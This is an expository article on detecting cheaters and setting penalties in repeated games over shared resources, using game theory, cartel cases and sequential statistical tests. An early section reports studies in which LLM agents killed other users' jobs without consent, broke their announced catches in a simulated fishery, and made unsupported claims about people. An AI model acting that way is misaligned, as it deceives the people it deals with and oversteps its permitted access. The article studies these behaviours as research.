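# Detecting cheaters and designing penalties in repeated games over shared resources

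## The problem and the example used throughout

A shared resource is one that several participants use, where each one's use reduces the amount or quality left for the others. Examples include fish stocks, radio channels and computing budgets. A participant is any person, firm or AI agent that uses the resource and can choose its own actions. Participants who repeatedly use the same resource often settle on limits, and each can then gain by exceeding its limit while the others keep to theirs.

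Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats this situation as a repeated game. In each round, called the stage game, all participants choose an action without seeing the others' choices and then receive a payoff. The same participants play the stage game repeatedly and can base each choice on what they saw in earlier rounds. Economists developed much of the theory to explain how rival firms keep prices high without a legally enforceable contract. Anyone enforcing a quota can use the same tools to work out how closely to monitor, how much evidence to wait for and how large a penalty to set.

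### Two ways to cheat

A scheme for sharing a resource gives each participant an agreed action for each round, such as staying within a quota. A deviation is any other action. A misreport is a false statement about one's use, one's needs or what one has observed. The two often go together, because a participant who has overused the resource wants to hide it. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fishing fleets in New England, pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included falsely reporting his catch. He recorded about 780,000 pounds of cod, sole and other fish with tight quotas as haddock or other species with quota to spare.

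Cartels face the same two problems. The makers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, agreed on prices and sales volumes in the 1990s, and any of them could sell more than its allotment and understate its sales to the rest. Whereas a fishing quota protects the stock, a cartel's quota harms customers by raising the price they pay, so a competition authority wants the agreement to fail. The mathematics of policing the agreement is the same in both cases, so cartel records are useful evidence here even though cartels do harm.

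In an ad hoc wireless network, which has no base stations, devices relay one another's data packets. Relaying uses energy, so a selfish device sends its own packets and drops its neighbours'. Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* that a packet can also fail because the radio channel is briefly poor, so neighbours may mistake a cooperative device for a selfish one. A selfish device can also avoid detection by attributing the packets it drops to the channel.

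AI agents already overuse shared resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and took some of the sites down with the traffic. Those crawlers had no agreement to break. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran a controlled test in which each of several researchers had an agent and all the agents drew on one overnight budget of tokens, the units of text by which providers meter language models. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 agents never. Episodes with such takeovers usually completed more valuable work than episodes of the same scenario without them, so a deviation can hurt its victim and still raise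 the total value of the work. In a separate group-booking task, more than half of the Claude teams' episodes contained claims about people that the speaker's information did not support. A language model labelled the claims, and nobody checked its labels against human judgment.

Breaking a promise is also different from overusing a resource. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared a simulated lake for ten rounds. Each agent announced a catch of zero to five fish, then chose its real catch in private. If the total passed 15, the lake collapsed and everyone earned nothing for the round. GPT-5.2 agents departed from their announcements 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 agents 54% and Llama 4 Maverick agents 10%. The GPT and Claude groups averaged about 1.1 fish per agent per round, while an even split at the limit would have given 3. But in another game, where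 five diners split a bill, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements and earned almost exactly the best shared payoff, so a scheme that penalised every false announcement would have punished them for cooperating.

Psychologists use "cheater detection" for a proposed human ability to spot people who break social rules, which is a different subject.

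### One round of the running example

Five participants share a resource, and each has a quota. If all five keep to their quotas, each earns 10 a round. A participant who overuses adds 4 to its own payoff and takes 2 from each of the other four. Each participant's payoff then depends on its own choice and on how many of the others overuse:

| Others who overuse | Payoff from keeping to the quota | Payoff from overusing |
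|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |

In every row, a participant gets 4 more by overusing. Overuse is therefore the best choice in a single round whatever a participant expects the others to do, and if all five reason this way, each ends up with 6. Each participant who overuses also reduces the others' combined payoff by 8, so the group's total falls by 4 each time, from 50 when nobody overuses to 30 when everybody does. Overuse by all five is the stage game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone.

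Promises do not change this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, define the "deception incentive" as the most a player could gain by privately departing from its announcement while the others keep to theirs. In this example, it is 4 for any player who has promised to keep to the quota. The study tested nine language models in six one-round games without penalties, and they departed from announcements the researchers had assigned them in 56.6% of scenarios.

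### Patience and the end of the game

Repetition helps only if participants care about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes next round and 8.1 if it comes the round after. Hoang and colleagues also interpret δ as the probability that the game continues after each round. Participants then expect ten rounds in all if δ is 0.9, and two if δ is 0.5. A participant who expects to leave soon is therefore as hard to deter as an impatient one. A participant's continuation payoff is the value to it of all future rounds, given what has happened so far. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, follows the usual practice of multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ, which puts the payoff of the whole repeated game on the same scale as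 that of one round.

The benefit of repetition disappears if players know which round is last. Nobody can be punished after that round, so everyone overuses the resource in it. Since overuse in the last round is certain, it can't serve as a threat in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. When the stage game has a single equilibrium, as this one does, the only credible outcome is overuse in every round, however many rounds there are. However, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that anecdotes and experiments both point to cooperation in long games of fixed length. They show that a small doubt about whether some player is fully rational can be enough to support it. A designer would still do well not to announce the final round.

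### Deterrence by permanent breakdown

Suppose that everyone sees every action at the end of each round and that the game has no known end. The five adopt a simple rule: keep to the quota as long as nobody has ever overused, and after any overuse, overuse for good. Game theorists call such a rule a trigger strategy, because a set signal switches it from cooperation to punishment. A participant who keeps to the quota earns 10 in every round, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) today. One who overuses earns 14 now and 6 in each later round. Cooperation therefore requires

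10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Subtracting the cooperative payoffs round by round turns this into

4 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ ≥ 0.5.

This inequality is the incentive constraint. Its left side is the gain from cheating, and its right side is the resulting loss of 4 a round from the next round onwards. At δ = 0.9, keeping to the quota is worth 100 and cheating 68. At δ = 0.4, keeping to the quota is worth about 16.7 and cheating 18, so the agreement fails. Hoang and colleagues give a general formula for trigger strategies, in which the critical δ is the gain from deviating divided by the gap between the deviation payoff and the punishment payoff. Here it is (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5.

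The agreement is self-enforcing because it depends only on the participants' interest in future rounds, not on an outside authority. But a single mistake ends cooperation permanently, which is largely why punishments of limited length exist.

The calculation covered only one plan, which was to overuse once and then go along with the breakdown. There are infinitely many others, but the one-shot deviation principle removes the need to examine them. Under this principle, a set of strategies is an equilibrium after every possible history (subgame perfect) exactly when no participant, at any point, can gain by changing its action in one round and then returning to the rule. Because δ is below 1, gains in the far future add almost nothing, so any plan that beats the rule must still beat it if the participant returns to the rule after enough rounds. If no single departure brings a gain, the participant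 does at least as well without the last departure in this shortened plan. Repeating the step removes every departure, so the plan cannot have beaten the rule.

For the breakdown rule, this leaves two kinds of history to check. If nobody has overused, the incentive constraint above applies. If somebody has, the rule requires everyone to overuse, and a participant who kept to its quota for one round would earn 2 instead of 6 without affecting later rounds. Both conditions hold when δ is at least 0.5, so the threat is credible.

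Careless schemes fail the second check. Suppose the rule also required each of the four others to spend 1 on cutting the offender's nets, with no consequence for staying at home. Each would save 1 by staying at home, so nobody would cut the nets, and a would-be offender could predict this.

### Deterrence by an outside fine

Many resources do have an enforcer, a body or program with the power to impose penalties, such as a fisheries agency or the software that allocates a computing budget. An enforcer rarely sees everything. Let p be the detection rate, the chance that an alarm sounds against a participant in a round when it overuses, and q the false-alarm rate, the chance that the alarm sounds when it has kept to its quota. Each alarm brings a fine P. With the others at their quotas, a participant expects 10 − qP from keeping to its own and 14 − pP from overusing. Keeping to the quota is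 at least as good when

(p − q)P ≥ 4.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, the fine P must be at least 4/0.55, or about 7.3. A designer who ignored false alarms would divide 4 by 0.6 and set the fine at about 6.7. An honest participant would then expect about 9.67 a round and a cheater would expect 10, so cheating would still leave a participant better off.

False alarms also make innocent participants lose money. At a fine of 7.3, each loses about 0.36 a round, or 1.8 for the whole group, unless the enforcer returns the money in a way that does not depend on the alarms. These losses grow quickly as the alarm gets less accurate. With q at 0.3, the smallest sufficient fine is 13.3 and each innocent participant loses 4 a round, which leaves them with 6, the same as with no quotas. When p equals q, no fine is large enough to deter cheating.

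Misreports do harm by lowering the detection rate, p. If overusers can falsify their logs well enough to halve p to 0.3, the fine has to rise to 16, and honest participants lose 0.8 a round even though their behavior has not changed.

This condition does not include the discount factor, so a fine deters even a participant who will leave tomorrow, provided the enforcer can collect it. The formula assumes that participants weigh gains and losses by their expected value and that the alarm identifies an individual. If the alarm shows only that somebody overused the resource, the enforcer must also establish who did, which is the problem of attribution.

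### The folk theorem

Permanent breakdown is one instance of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If participants are patient enough and can observe enough of what the others do, almost any feasible division of payoffs can last as an equilibrium, as long as it gives each participant more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

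That floor is the minimax payoff. In the running example, the worst the other four can do to a participant is to overuse the resource, and its best reply is to overuse too, which gives it 6. The breakdown already reduces everyone to this payoff, so the game allows no harsher punishment. For δ below 0.5, the only equilibrium is overuse in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin give a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which many new equilibria likewise appear at once when δ reaches one half. To deter less patient participants, a designer has to add something from outside the stage game, such as a fine or exclusion from the resource.

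In other games the floor lies below the one-shot equilibrium payoff, and pushing an offender down to it may hurt the punishers as well. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the theorem still holds when every threat must be credible, though for more than two players they add a condition ensuring that the group can reward those who carried out a punishment.

The theorem establishes which outcomes can last but does not predict which one will occur. Ten each is an equilibrium outcome if participants are sufficiently patient. So is an arrangement in which one favoured participant overuses every third round while the other four keep to their quotas and average about 9.3. Permanent overuse by everyone is an equilibrium at any δ. Participants therefore need a rule they all know and the patience to sustain it.

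The requirement of observation is a matter of degree, and patience can partly make up for poor observation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ].

All three quantities are averages over the course of play. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals the group sees. For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, it equals (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)]. The variance term is there because the group deters cheating by making future payoffs depend on the signals, and when the signals are noisy, payoffs must sometimes fall even though everybody complied.

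The alarm with rates of 0.6 and 0.05 has a detectability of about 6.4, and an alarm with rates of 0.4 and 0.2 has a detectability of 0.25. For the same variance of payoffs, δ/(1 − δ) must be about 25 times as large with the second alarm. A group just patient enough to meet the bound at δ = 0.5 with the first alarm would therefore need a δ of about 0.96 with the second.

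## Choosing what to observe and working out who deviated

A designer can meter the total use of a resource, meter each participant separately, measure the state of the resource itself, or rely on neighbours to observe one another. This choice limits the available penalties because fines and exclusion, unlike a general breakdown of cooperation, require identifying the offender.

In the running example, suppose that each quota is 20 units a round and that overusing means taking 30. A meter on total use reads 100 when all five participants comply and 110 when one overuses. The higher reading proves that someone overused but does not identify who. Participants who keep to their quotas can learn the same thing without the meter, because each earns 8 instead of 10 when one other participant overuses. Each of them can also rule itself out, which leaves four suspects, while an outside enforcer has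 five.

The breakdown rule still works if the meter is exact, because it only requires knowing that someone overused. Deterring less patient participants also requires identifying who overused.

| What the designer observes | What one overuse does to it | Does it identify the participant? |
|---|---|---|
| Total use | Raises the total by 10 | No |
| Each participant's use | Raises that participant's reading | Yes, unless participants can bypass the meter or use someone else's account |
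| State of the resource | Lowers it, perhaps later, along with natural changes | No, and it may not even prove that anyone overused |
| Neighbours' observations | Changes what the offender's neighbours see | Possibly to the neighbours, but everyone else depends on their reports |

Individual meters are the obvious choice where they are affordable, but they identify cheaters only if each reading accurately reflects one participant's use. Carlos Rafael's catch reports were individual records, and he falsified them. When several AI agents share one login, a meter on that login records only their total use.

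It also matters who sees the result. In the lectures *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) calls monitoring perfect when everyone sees every action and public when everyone sees the same signal. Private monitoring is the general case, in which each participant may see something different. For example, monitoring is public among firms that watch a common market price and private among firms that see only their own sales. A public signal lets everyone begin a punishment in the same round. With private signals, one participant may have grounds to punish that the others can't see, so the punisher looks to them like a cheater.

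### When two participants leave the same trace

Suppose the meter on total use is noisy. Its alarm sounds in 5% of rounds when everyone complies and in 60% of rounds when one participant overuses. The table compares this alarm with separate alarms for two of the participants, A and B. The separate alarms have the same error rates and work independently of each other.

| | Single alarm on total use sounds | Separate alarms: neither | Only A's | Only B's | Both |
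|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overuses | 5% | 90.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| A overuses | 60% | 38% | 57% | 2% | 3% |
| B overuses | 60% | 38% | 2% | 57% | 3% |

With the single alarm, the rows for A and B are identical. If the group made A pay B whenever the alarm sounded, B would profit from setting it off by overusing. So everyone has to lose after an alarm, for instance through a period when everyone overuses the resource. The error rates are the same as in the earlier calculation of the fine, so the loss after each alarm must be worth at least 7.3 to each participant, and false alarms reduce each one's payoff by about 0.36 a round. Unlike a fine, which the others can receive, this loss benefits nobody.

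Greater patience does not reduce this loss. A more patient group can make breakdowns rarer or shorter, but the loss after each alarm must still have a present value of 7.3. Wolitzky calculates that, in a game with two partners, the best payoff under rules that treat both alike does not depend on δ once δ is high enough for cooperation. The same calculation for the five participants gives 9.64 each instead of 10 for every δ of at least two-thirds.

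Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found a similar limit for all equilibria of a game in which two partners see only whether their joint project succeeded. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. At one cost of effort in the range studied, an efficient equal arrangement would give each partner about 0.36 a round. No equilibrium gives them more than 0.30 on average, however patient they are, and a single round gives 0.27. The partners reach 0.30 by working harder than is efficient, so that success is certain and any failure proves that somebody shirked. Radner and colleagues attribute the loss to imperfect monitoring on both sides. If only one partner is hard to monitor, that partner's rewards can come out of the other's share, and nothing need be wasted.

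Separate alarms make the same kind of transfer possible in the running example. A participant whose alarm goes off pays 7.3 to the other four. A participant's own action does not affect what it receives from the others, so overusing brings no gain. When everyone complies, the payments cancel out on average and each participant earns the full 10. Participants will pay voluntarily if refusal leads to a breakdown. At δ = 0.9, a breakdown lowers a participant's payoff by 36, far more than the payment.

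In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) turned this contrast into a general condition that no deviation by one participant may produce the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by another. If suitable actions meet this condition, patient participants can again come close to almost any payoffs the folk theorem allows.

The usual test is whether the rows of the table are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others. Rows can differ and still fail this test. Suppose the single alarm caught A's overuse 60% of the time and B's 40%. If A overused in about 64% of rounds, the alarm would sound as often as if B overused in every round. When each participant can only comply or overuse, passing the test requires at least three distinguishable signals for every pair, so one alarm that either sounds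 or stays silent always fails.

The condition does not require the designer to know how somebody cheated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin use a weaker version in *Erratum*, a correction to one of their 1994 proofs. Under this version, two ways of cheating by the same participant may look alike, as long as the signals still distinguish that participant from everyone else. For example, a fisheries agency could be unable to tell night fishing from a false logbook and still fine the right boat.

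All this assumes that participants know the table. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) drops that assumption and gives identification conditions under which a folk theorem still holds. However, a designer who has never measured the rows cannot check whether those conditions hold.

### Making the offender's name common knowledge

Neighbours' observations are private, so the witnesses must inform everyone else before the group can act together. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, study when this is possible. The others can jointly punish an offender only if its identity is common knowledge among them, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose A and C both saw B overuse the resource, but A is unsure whether C saw it. A may hold back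 because a lone punisher could look like a second offender, and C may hold back for the same reason.

Berwanger and Ramanujam restate the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent, who may take over one player at any time and play in their place. The other players win only if they all name that player in the same round. They lose if they accuse the wrong player or if only some of them make the accusation. A detection strategy wins this game whenever someone deviates and otherwise keeps play on the agreed course.

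When the state of a game may be hidden, no algorithm can decide for every game whether there is a detection strategy that a program with finite memory could follow. The proof uses a game in which two suspects' deviations look identical to two honest participants. The honest pair can learn which suspect deviated only by steering a hidden system into a target state, and an older theorem shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether two partially informed partners can do this. The question may still be easy to answer for particular games.

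If participants can always work out the current state and only actions are hidden, an algorithm does exist, and it also constructs the strategy. The only uncertainty left is who deviated, if anyone. The list of suspects is finite and can only shrink as play continues, so the algorithm can track which suspects each participant still considers possible. The running example belongs to this class because the same stage game recurs every round, but a fishery whose unseen stock changes from year to year may not belong to it. Publishing stock measurements can make the algorithm applicable to such a fishery, even though the measurements don't identify who deviated. Both results assume that signals have no random error, which is not true of the alarms above.

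One example is a network of devices, or nodes, that communicate only by beeping. In each round a node beeps or stays silent, and a silent node learns whether at least one neighbour beeped, but not which one. The nodes follow a protocol, for example one that never lets more than a quarter of them beep at once. If five nodes form a line, A–B–C–D–E, and B beeps out of turn, D and E can learn of this only through C. If C reports it, D cannot tell whether B broke the protocol or C made up the report, because D would hear the same beeps in both cases.

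The line is weak because removing C would cut it in two. Berwanger and Ramanujam observe that every deviation needs at least two witnesses and that the news must reach everyone else by at least two separate paths. Detection is therefore impossible unless the network stays connected when any one node is removed, a property called two-connectedness.

Linking E to A turns the line into a ring and removes the weakness. When B beeps out of turn, A suspects B or E and C suspects B or D, so B is their only common suspect. The news can reach D through C and also through A and E, and a single liar cannot control both paths. But two-connectedness does not guarantee success. In a ring of four, A–B–C–D–A, B and D have the same neighbours, so A and C hear the same beep whichever of the two deviated, and the deviator can then imitate an innocent node.

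### False accusations

*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) assumes that each participant sees its neighbours' actions exactly and can send them free messages. The theorem states that if the network is two-connected, patient participants can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minimax payoffs, given a mild condition on the range of payoffs. Earlier work had shown that the result can fail without two-connectedness.

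Messages also create a new way to cheat. In Benso's scheme, the group punishes an offender and then rewards the punishers, so a participant might accuse an innocent neighbour to collect the reward. To counter this, the protocol attaches a fresh random number, called the authentication key, to every message. Only the sender's neighbours receive the key directly.

Suppose that on the ring of five B tells its neighbours, A and C, that A has overused. The steps are as follows.

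1. A knows that the report is false and sends B's key on to E, which marks B's message as a lie. (Had B told the truth, A would have sent on a meaningless random number instead.)
2. E passes the key to D, and D passes it to C.
3. C compares this key with the one it received from B. They match, so C discards the accusation.

C accepts an accusation only after hearing it four times within a block of seven rounds, which gives a challenge enough time to travel round the ring the other way. The check also depends on A receiving the same message as C, so a designer who borrows the idea should make accusations visible to all of the accuser's neighbours. Benso's scheme does not punish a false accuser, but the false accusation has no effect.

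A liar can also abuse the challenge by circulating the key of a truthful message to discredit it. Benso argues that stopping true news takes at least four rounds of lying in one direction and eight in both. A block has only seven rounds and the theorem allows one liar per round, so at least one more participant should learn the truth in each block. This count assumes that the liars on the two sides are different participants, but in the first block the offender is next to both witnesses and could attack both reports in a single message. The proof does not treat this case separately. The theorem also excludes simultaneous deviations, and Benso leaves coalitions as an open problem.

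The protocol is slow even when it works. On the ring of five, everyone knows the offender after at most 15 rounds, and punishment begins in the next round. If the breakdown in the running example could start only then, an offender could overuse for 16 rounds before losing anything, and the δ needed to deter overuse would rise from 0.5 to about 0.96.

### When more information helps the cheater

Some cartels chose to share only their members' combined figures. In the isostatic graphite cartel's Italian meetings, firms passed round a calculator and each added its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Producers of copper plumbing tubes at first circulated a spreadsheet of each firm's deliveries, but from 1998 they sent their figures to a statistical bureau that returned only totals.

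One explanation, from Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), is that more information makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel fit its prices to the market, but also helps each firm choose when and where to cheat. To see this last effect in the running example, suppose that overusing adds 2 in half the rounds and 6 in the other half, at random. Participants who cannot tell the rounds apart weigh an average gain of 4, and the breakdown rule holds at δ = 0.5. If a public display of everyone's use shows which rounds are valuable, the threat must outweigh a gain of 6, which requires a δ of at least 0.6.

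Their theorem concerns firms that each have a cost advantage in a home market and agree to stay out of the others' markets. Under its conditions, more precise information never lowers the patience the agreement needs, and it can raise it. The main conditions are:

- A firm always notices when a rival enters its home market, so extra data add nothing to detection.
- A firm's own costs and its past home demand are all it needs to set its best home price.
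- Firms can observe one another's costs, which lets them make punishments as harsh as possible.

There is also a technical condition on how the signals combine. In one of their examples, ten firms face demand that is either high or low, with an 80% chance of staying the same from one round to the next. Their formulas give a profit from the best one-round deviation of about 10.8 when firms see only total industry sales, and about 12.4 when they see every firm's prices and sales.

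The result depends on perfect detection. In another example, greater precision helps participants both detect entry and time their cheating, and collusion is easiest to sustain at an intermediate level of precision. Under public monitoring, where everyone sees the same signal and bases their actions only on the public record, greater precision cannot make collusion harder to sustain, because the group can always agree to ignore the extra detail. Participants with private information cannot commit to ignoring it.

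The cartel records fit the theory only loosely. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on coarse data also divided up home markets, compared with 10 of 20 others, but Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this difference is not statistically significant. Firms may also have been more willing to report their sales if rivals would not see them. Still, the copper producers' arrangement suggests that a quota scheme with reliable individual meters should by default send the detailed readings to the enforcer and show participants only totals. A scheme that depends on neighbours as witnesses cannot do this, because they need to see the actions they report.

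### Signs that attribution is failing

A designer who meters both total and individual use can compare them. If the total is 110 units and the five individual readings add up to 100, somebody took 10 units that the individual meters did not record. The comparison cannot show who took them, but it shows that a clean individual record is weak evidence of compliance.

Separate alarms should also be independent of each other. If five independent alarms each have a 5% false-alarm rate, two or more will go off falsely in the same round about once in 44 rounds. If two or more go off together much more often than that, either several participants are overusing or something that affects everyone, such as a poor breeding season, is setting off the alarms.

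If overuse continues at the same rate while the group excludes the named offender, the group has either punished the wrong participant or missed another offender. Where neighbours act as witnesses, the designer should look for accusations that always arrive by the same path and for participants who start punishing in different rounds, since these suggest that the offender's name never became common knowledge. The most direct test is to have a known participant overuse on purpose and see whom the scheme identifies.

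## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

The designer decides how high a meter reading must be to count as evidence of overuse. This threshold determines both the detection rate p and the false-alarm rate q, which are rarely known at the start.

Suppose a participant with a quota of 20 units takes 22. In the running example, overusing by 10 units brings 4 a round, so at the same rate 2 extra units bring 0.8. The participant has its own meter, whose readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around its true use, with a standard deviation of 5 units and independent errors in each round.

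### Setting the threshold

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a reading is if the participant took 22 units than if it took 20. With normal noise it equals

exp[0.08 × (reading − 21)].

A reading of 21 gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither explanation. A reading of 30 is about twice as probable from a cheater as from an honest participant. Ratios from independent rounds multiply, so the evidence from a given number of rounds depends only on the average reading. Neyman and Pearson showed that flagging a participant when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold catches at least as many cheaters as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. The designer therefore only has to choose the threshold and the number of rounds.

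With one round and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is a reading of 28.2, and a cheater exceeds it only 11% of the time. Averaging 25 rounds cuts the standard deviation from 5 to 1. The threshold falls to 21.6 and the detection rate rises to 64%. With 100 rounds the test catches 99% of cheats. Lowering the false-alarm rate costs detections at every length:

| Rounds averaged | Cheats caught at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
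|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The number of rounds needed to detect overuse grows with the square of the ratio of noise to overuse. Catching 90% of cheats at a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 54 rounds when the overuse is 2 units and about 214 when it is 1 unit.

If the only aim is deterrence by a fine, strict thresholds look attractive. The smallest sufficient fine is the gain divided by p − q, so an honest participant expects to lose

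gain / (p/q − 1).

If the fine is just large enough to deter overuse, the amount honest participants lose to false alarms depends only on the gain from overuse and the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. A participant who overuses throughout a 25-round block gains 20. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the fine must be 34 to deter this, and honest participants lose an average of 1.70 per block. At 0.1%, the fine must be 146, but honest participants lose an average of only 0.15. The advantage of the lower false-alarm rate shrinks when participants can cheat in some rounds and comply in others.

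### Two ways to misread a flag

Testing more participants raises the chance of a false alarm. If all five participants are honest and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To bring that chance back to 5%, the designer has to lower the rate for each test to about 1%, and the 25-round test then catches only 37% of cheats.

A flagged participant is also less likely to be guilty than the 5% false-alarm rate suggests. Suppose 2% of 1,000 participants cheat. The 25-round test flags about 13 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest participants, so only about a fifth of those flagged are guilty. Running the test for 100 rounds catches the remaining cheats but still flags 49 honest participants, so the guilty share rises only to 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% at 100 rounds raises the share to 94%.

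The share of flagged participants who are guilty matters most for penalties that are hard to reverse, such as permanent exclusion. It is a poor guide to whether a fine deters cheating. If a fine deters everyone, every flagged participant is innocent, but the enforcer must still collect the fines or they will stop deterring.

### Review blocks

A player using a review strategy accumulates evidence over many rounds and then judges it all at once. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) analyses such strategies for an employer and a worker. The worker's effort sets the chance of success in each round, and the employer sees only successes and failures.

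1. For R rounds the employer pays the agreed reward, whatever the results.
2. The employer then counts the successes. The worker passes if the count is no more than a margin B below the number expected from the agreed effort.
3. After a pass, a new block begins. After a failure, both sides revert to the one-round equilibrium for M rounds (a length the designer also has to choose), and then a new block begins.

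With a quota of 20 units a round, a participant passes the test if its total reading over a block of R rounds stays below 20R + B. Radner lets B grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R itself. If B = 3R^0.75, for example, a 100-round block lets a participant exceed its quota by an average of 0.95 units a round, and an honest participant fails 2.9% of the time. A 1,600-round block reduces the allowed excess to 0.47 units a round, and an honest participant fails less than once in 10,000 blocks. Radner proved that if both sides are patient enough, suitable blocks bring their payoffs as close as desired to those of an efficient arrangement.

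The scheme is self-enforcing for both employer and worker. If the worker has already done well, the employer might want to stop paying before the block ends, so the worker responds to any missed payment with a long period of minimal effort.

The simplest way for participants who know the rule to exploit it is to cheat sparingly. The fine of 34 deters someone who would overuse in all 25 rounds, but overusing in 11 of them gains 8.8 and raises the chance of being flagged only from 5% to 22%, which adds 5.9 in expected fines. To deter even a single round of overuse, the fine has to be about 91, and honest participants then lose an average of 4.5 a block to false alarms. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the fine would have to be about 2,600 and honest participants would lose 2.6, so the strict threshold loses most of its advantage.

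Cheating early in the block is even harder to deter, because the fine comes at the end. At δ = 0.9, a fine due 24 rounds later is worth only 8% of its face value, so deterring overuse in the first round takes a fine of about 1,140. At δ = 0.99, the fine needed is 116. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, put the best block length on the order of 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which means at most tens of rounds at δ = 0.9 and hundreds at δ = 0.99.

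A participant who can see its own running total can also use it to decide when to overuse. A flag requires a total above 541. If the total stands at 400 after 20 rounds, overusing in the last five rounds raises the chance of a flag from about 0.01% to 0.27%. With a fine of 91, this adds 0.23 to the expected fine and brings in 4. A participant whose total has reached 470 is almost certain to be flagged anyway, so it too can overuse for the rest of the block with almost no increase in its expected fine. Radner noticed the same problem with the worker, who has no reason to try once the quota of successes is met or out of reach. He suggested sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the worker and making the penalty phase longer the further the count falls short.

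The suggestion, taken to its limit, removes the threshold altogether. An enforcer could charge each participant slightly more than 0.4 for every measured unit above 20 and pay the same amount for every unit below. Overuse would never be profitable, whatever the running total, and an honest participant would break even on average. Sugaya and Wolitzky recall a related result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom: the best contract for a worker who sees results as they come in but is paid at the end of the job is linear in those results. But a linear charge only works if the enforcer can pay participants as well as charge them, and a group relying on breakdowns has no such enforcer.

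### Testing while the evidence comes in

A fixed block keeps running even when the first ten readings have settled the matter. The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. For the 2-unit overuse, and with the same target error rates as the 25-round test, it runs like this:

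1. Start the participant's score at 0.
2. After each round, add 0.08 × (reading − 21), the logarithm of that round's likelihood ratio.
3. Flag the participant if the score reaches 2.55 and clear it if the score falls to −0.97. Otherwise take another reading.

The upper limit is the logarithm of 0.64/0.05, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. The lower limit is the logarithm of 0.36/0.95, the ratio of the rate of missing cheaters to the rate of correctly clearing honest participants. By a standard approximation, the test takes an average of about 13 rounds to clear or accuse an honest participant and about 20 for a cheater. It also makes slightly fewer errors than the 25-round test, because the score usually jumps a little past the limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer rounds on average, whether the participant is honest or not.

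The method can monitor people as well as meters. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that such monitoring of medical outcomes could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before the authorities did.

An enforcer who checks the evidence after every round needs a test designed for repeated checks. Applying the ordinary 5% test to the running average each round would eventually flag every honest participant. The enforcer can avoid this by flagging a participant only when the likelihood ratio of cheating to honesty reaches 20. For an honest participant, the expected ratio stays at 1 however many readings come in, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

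Wald's test assumes that the participant either cheats from the first round or never does. Somebody the test has just cleared can start cheating in the next round. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is built for that case. It keeps a score that never falls below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + reading − 21).

An alarm sounds when the score passes a limit. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says the amount to subtract should be halfway between the normal level and the level the designer wants to catch, here 20 and 22. The limit then determines how often false alarms occur. With a limit of about 42 units, an honest participant sets off the alarm roughly once in 500 rounds, as often as under a 5% test on successive 25-round blocks. The limit depends on the size of overuse the designer wants to catch. In a worked example with the same standard deviation, *Time Weighted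 Control Charts in Phase II* tunes the chart to a shift of 5 units, and a limit of 25 gives a false alarm every 465 observations.

The table compares three rules that each produce one false alarm in about 500 rounds. It assumes cheating starts at a random point in a block.

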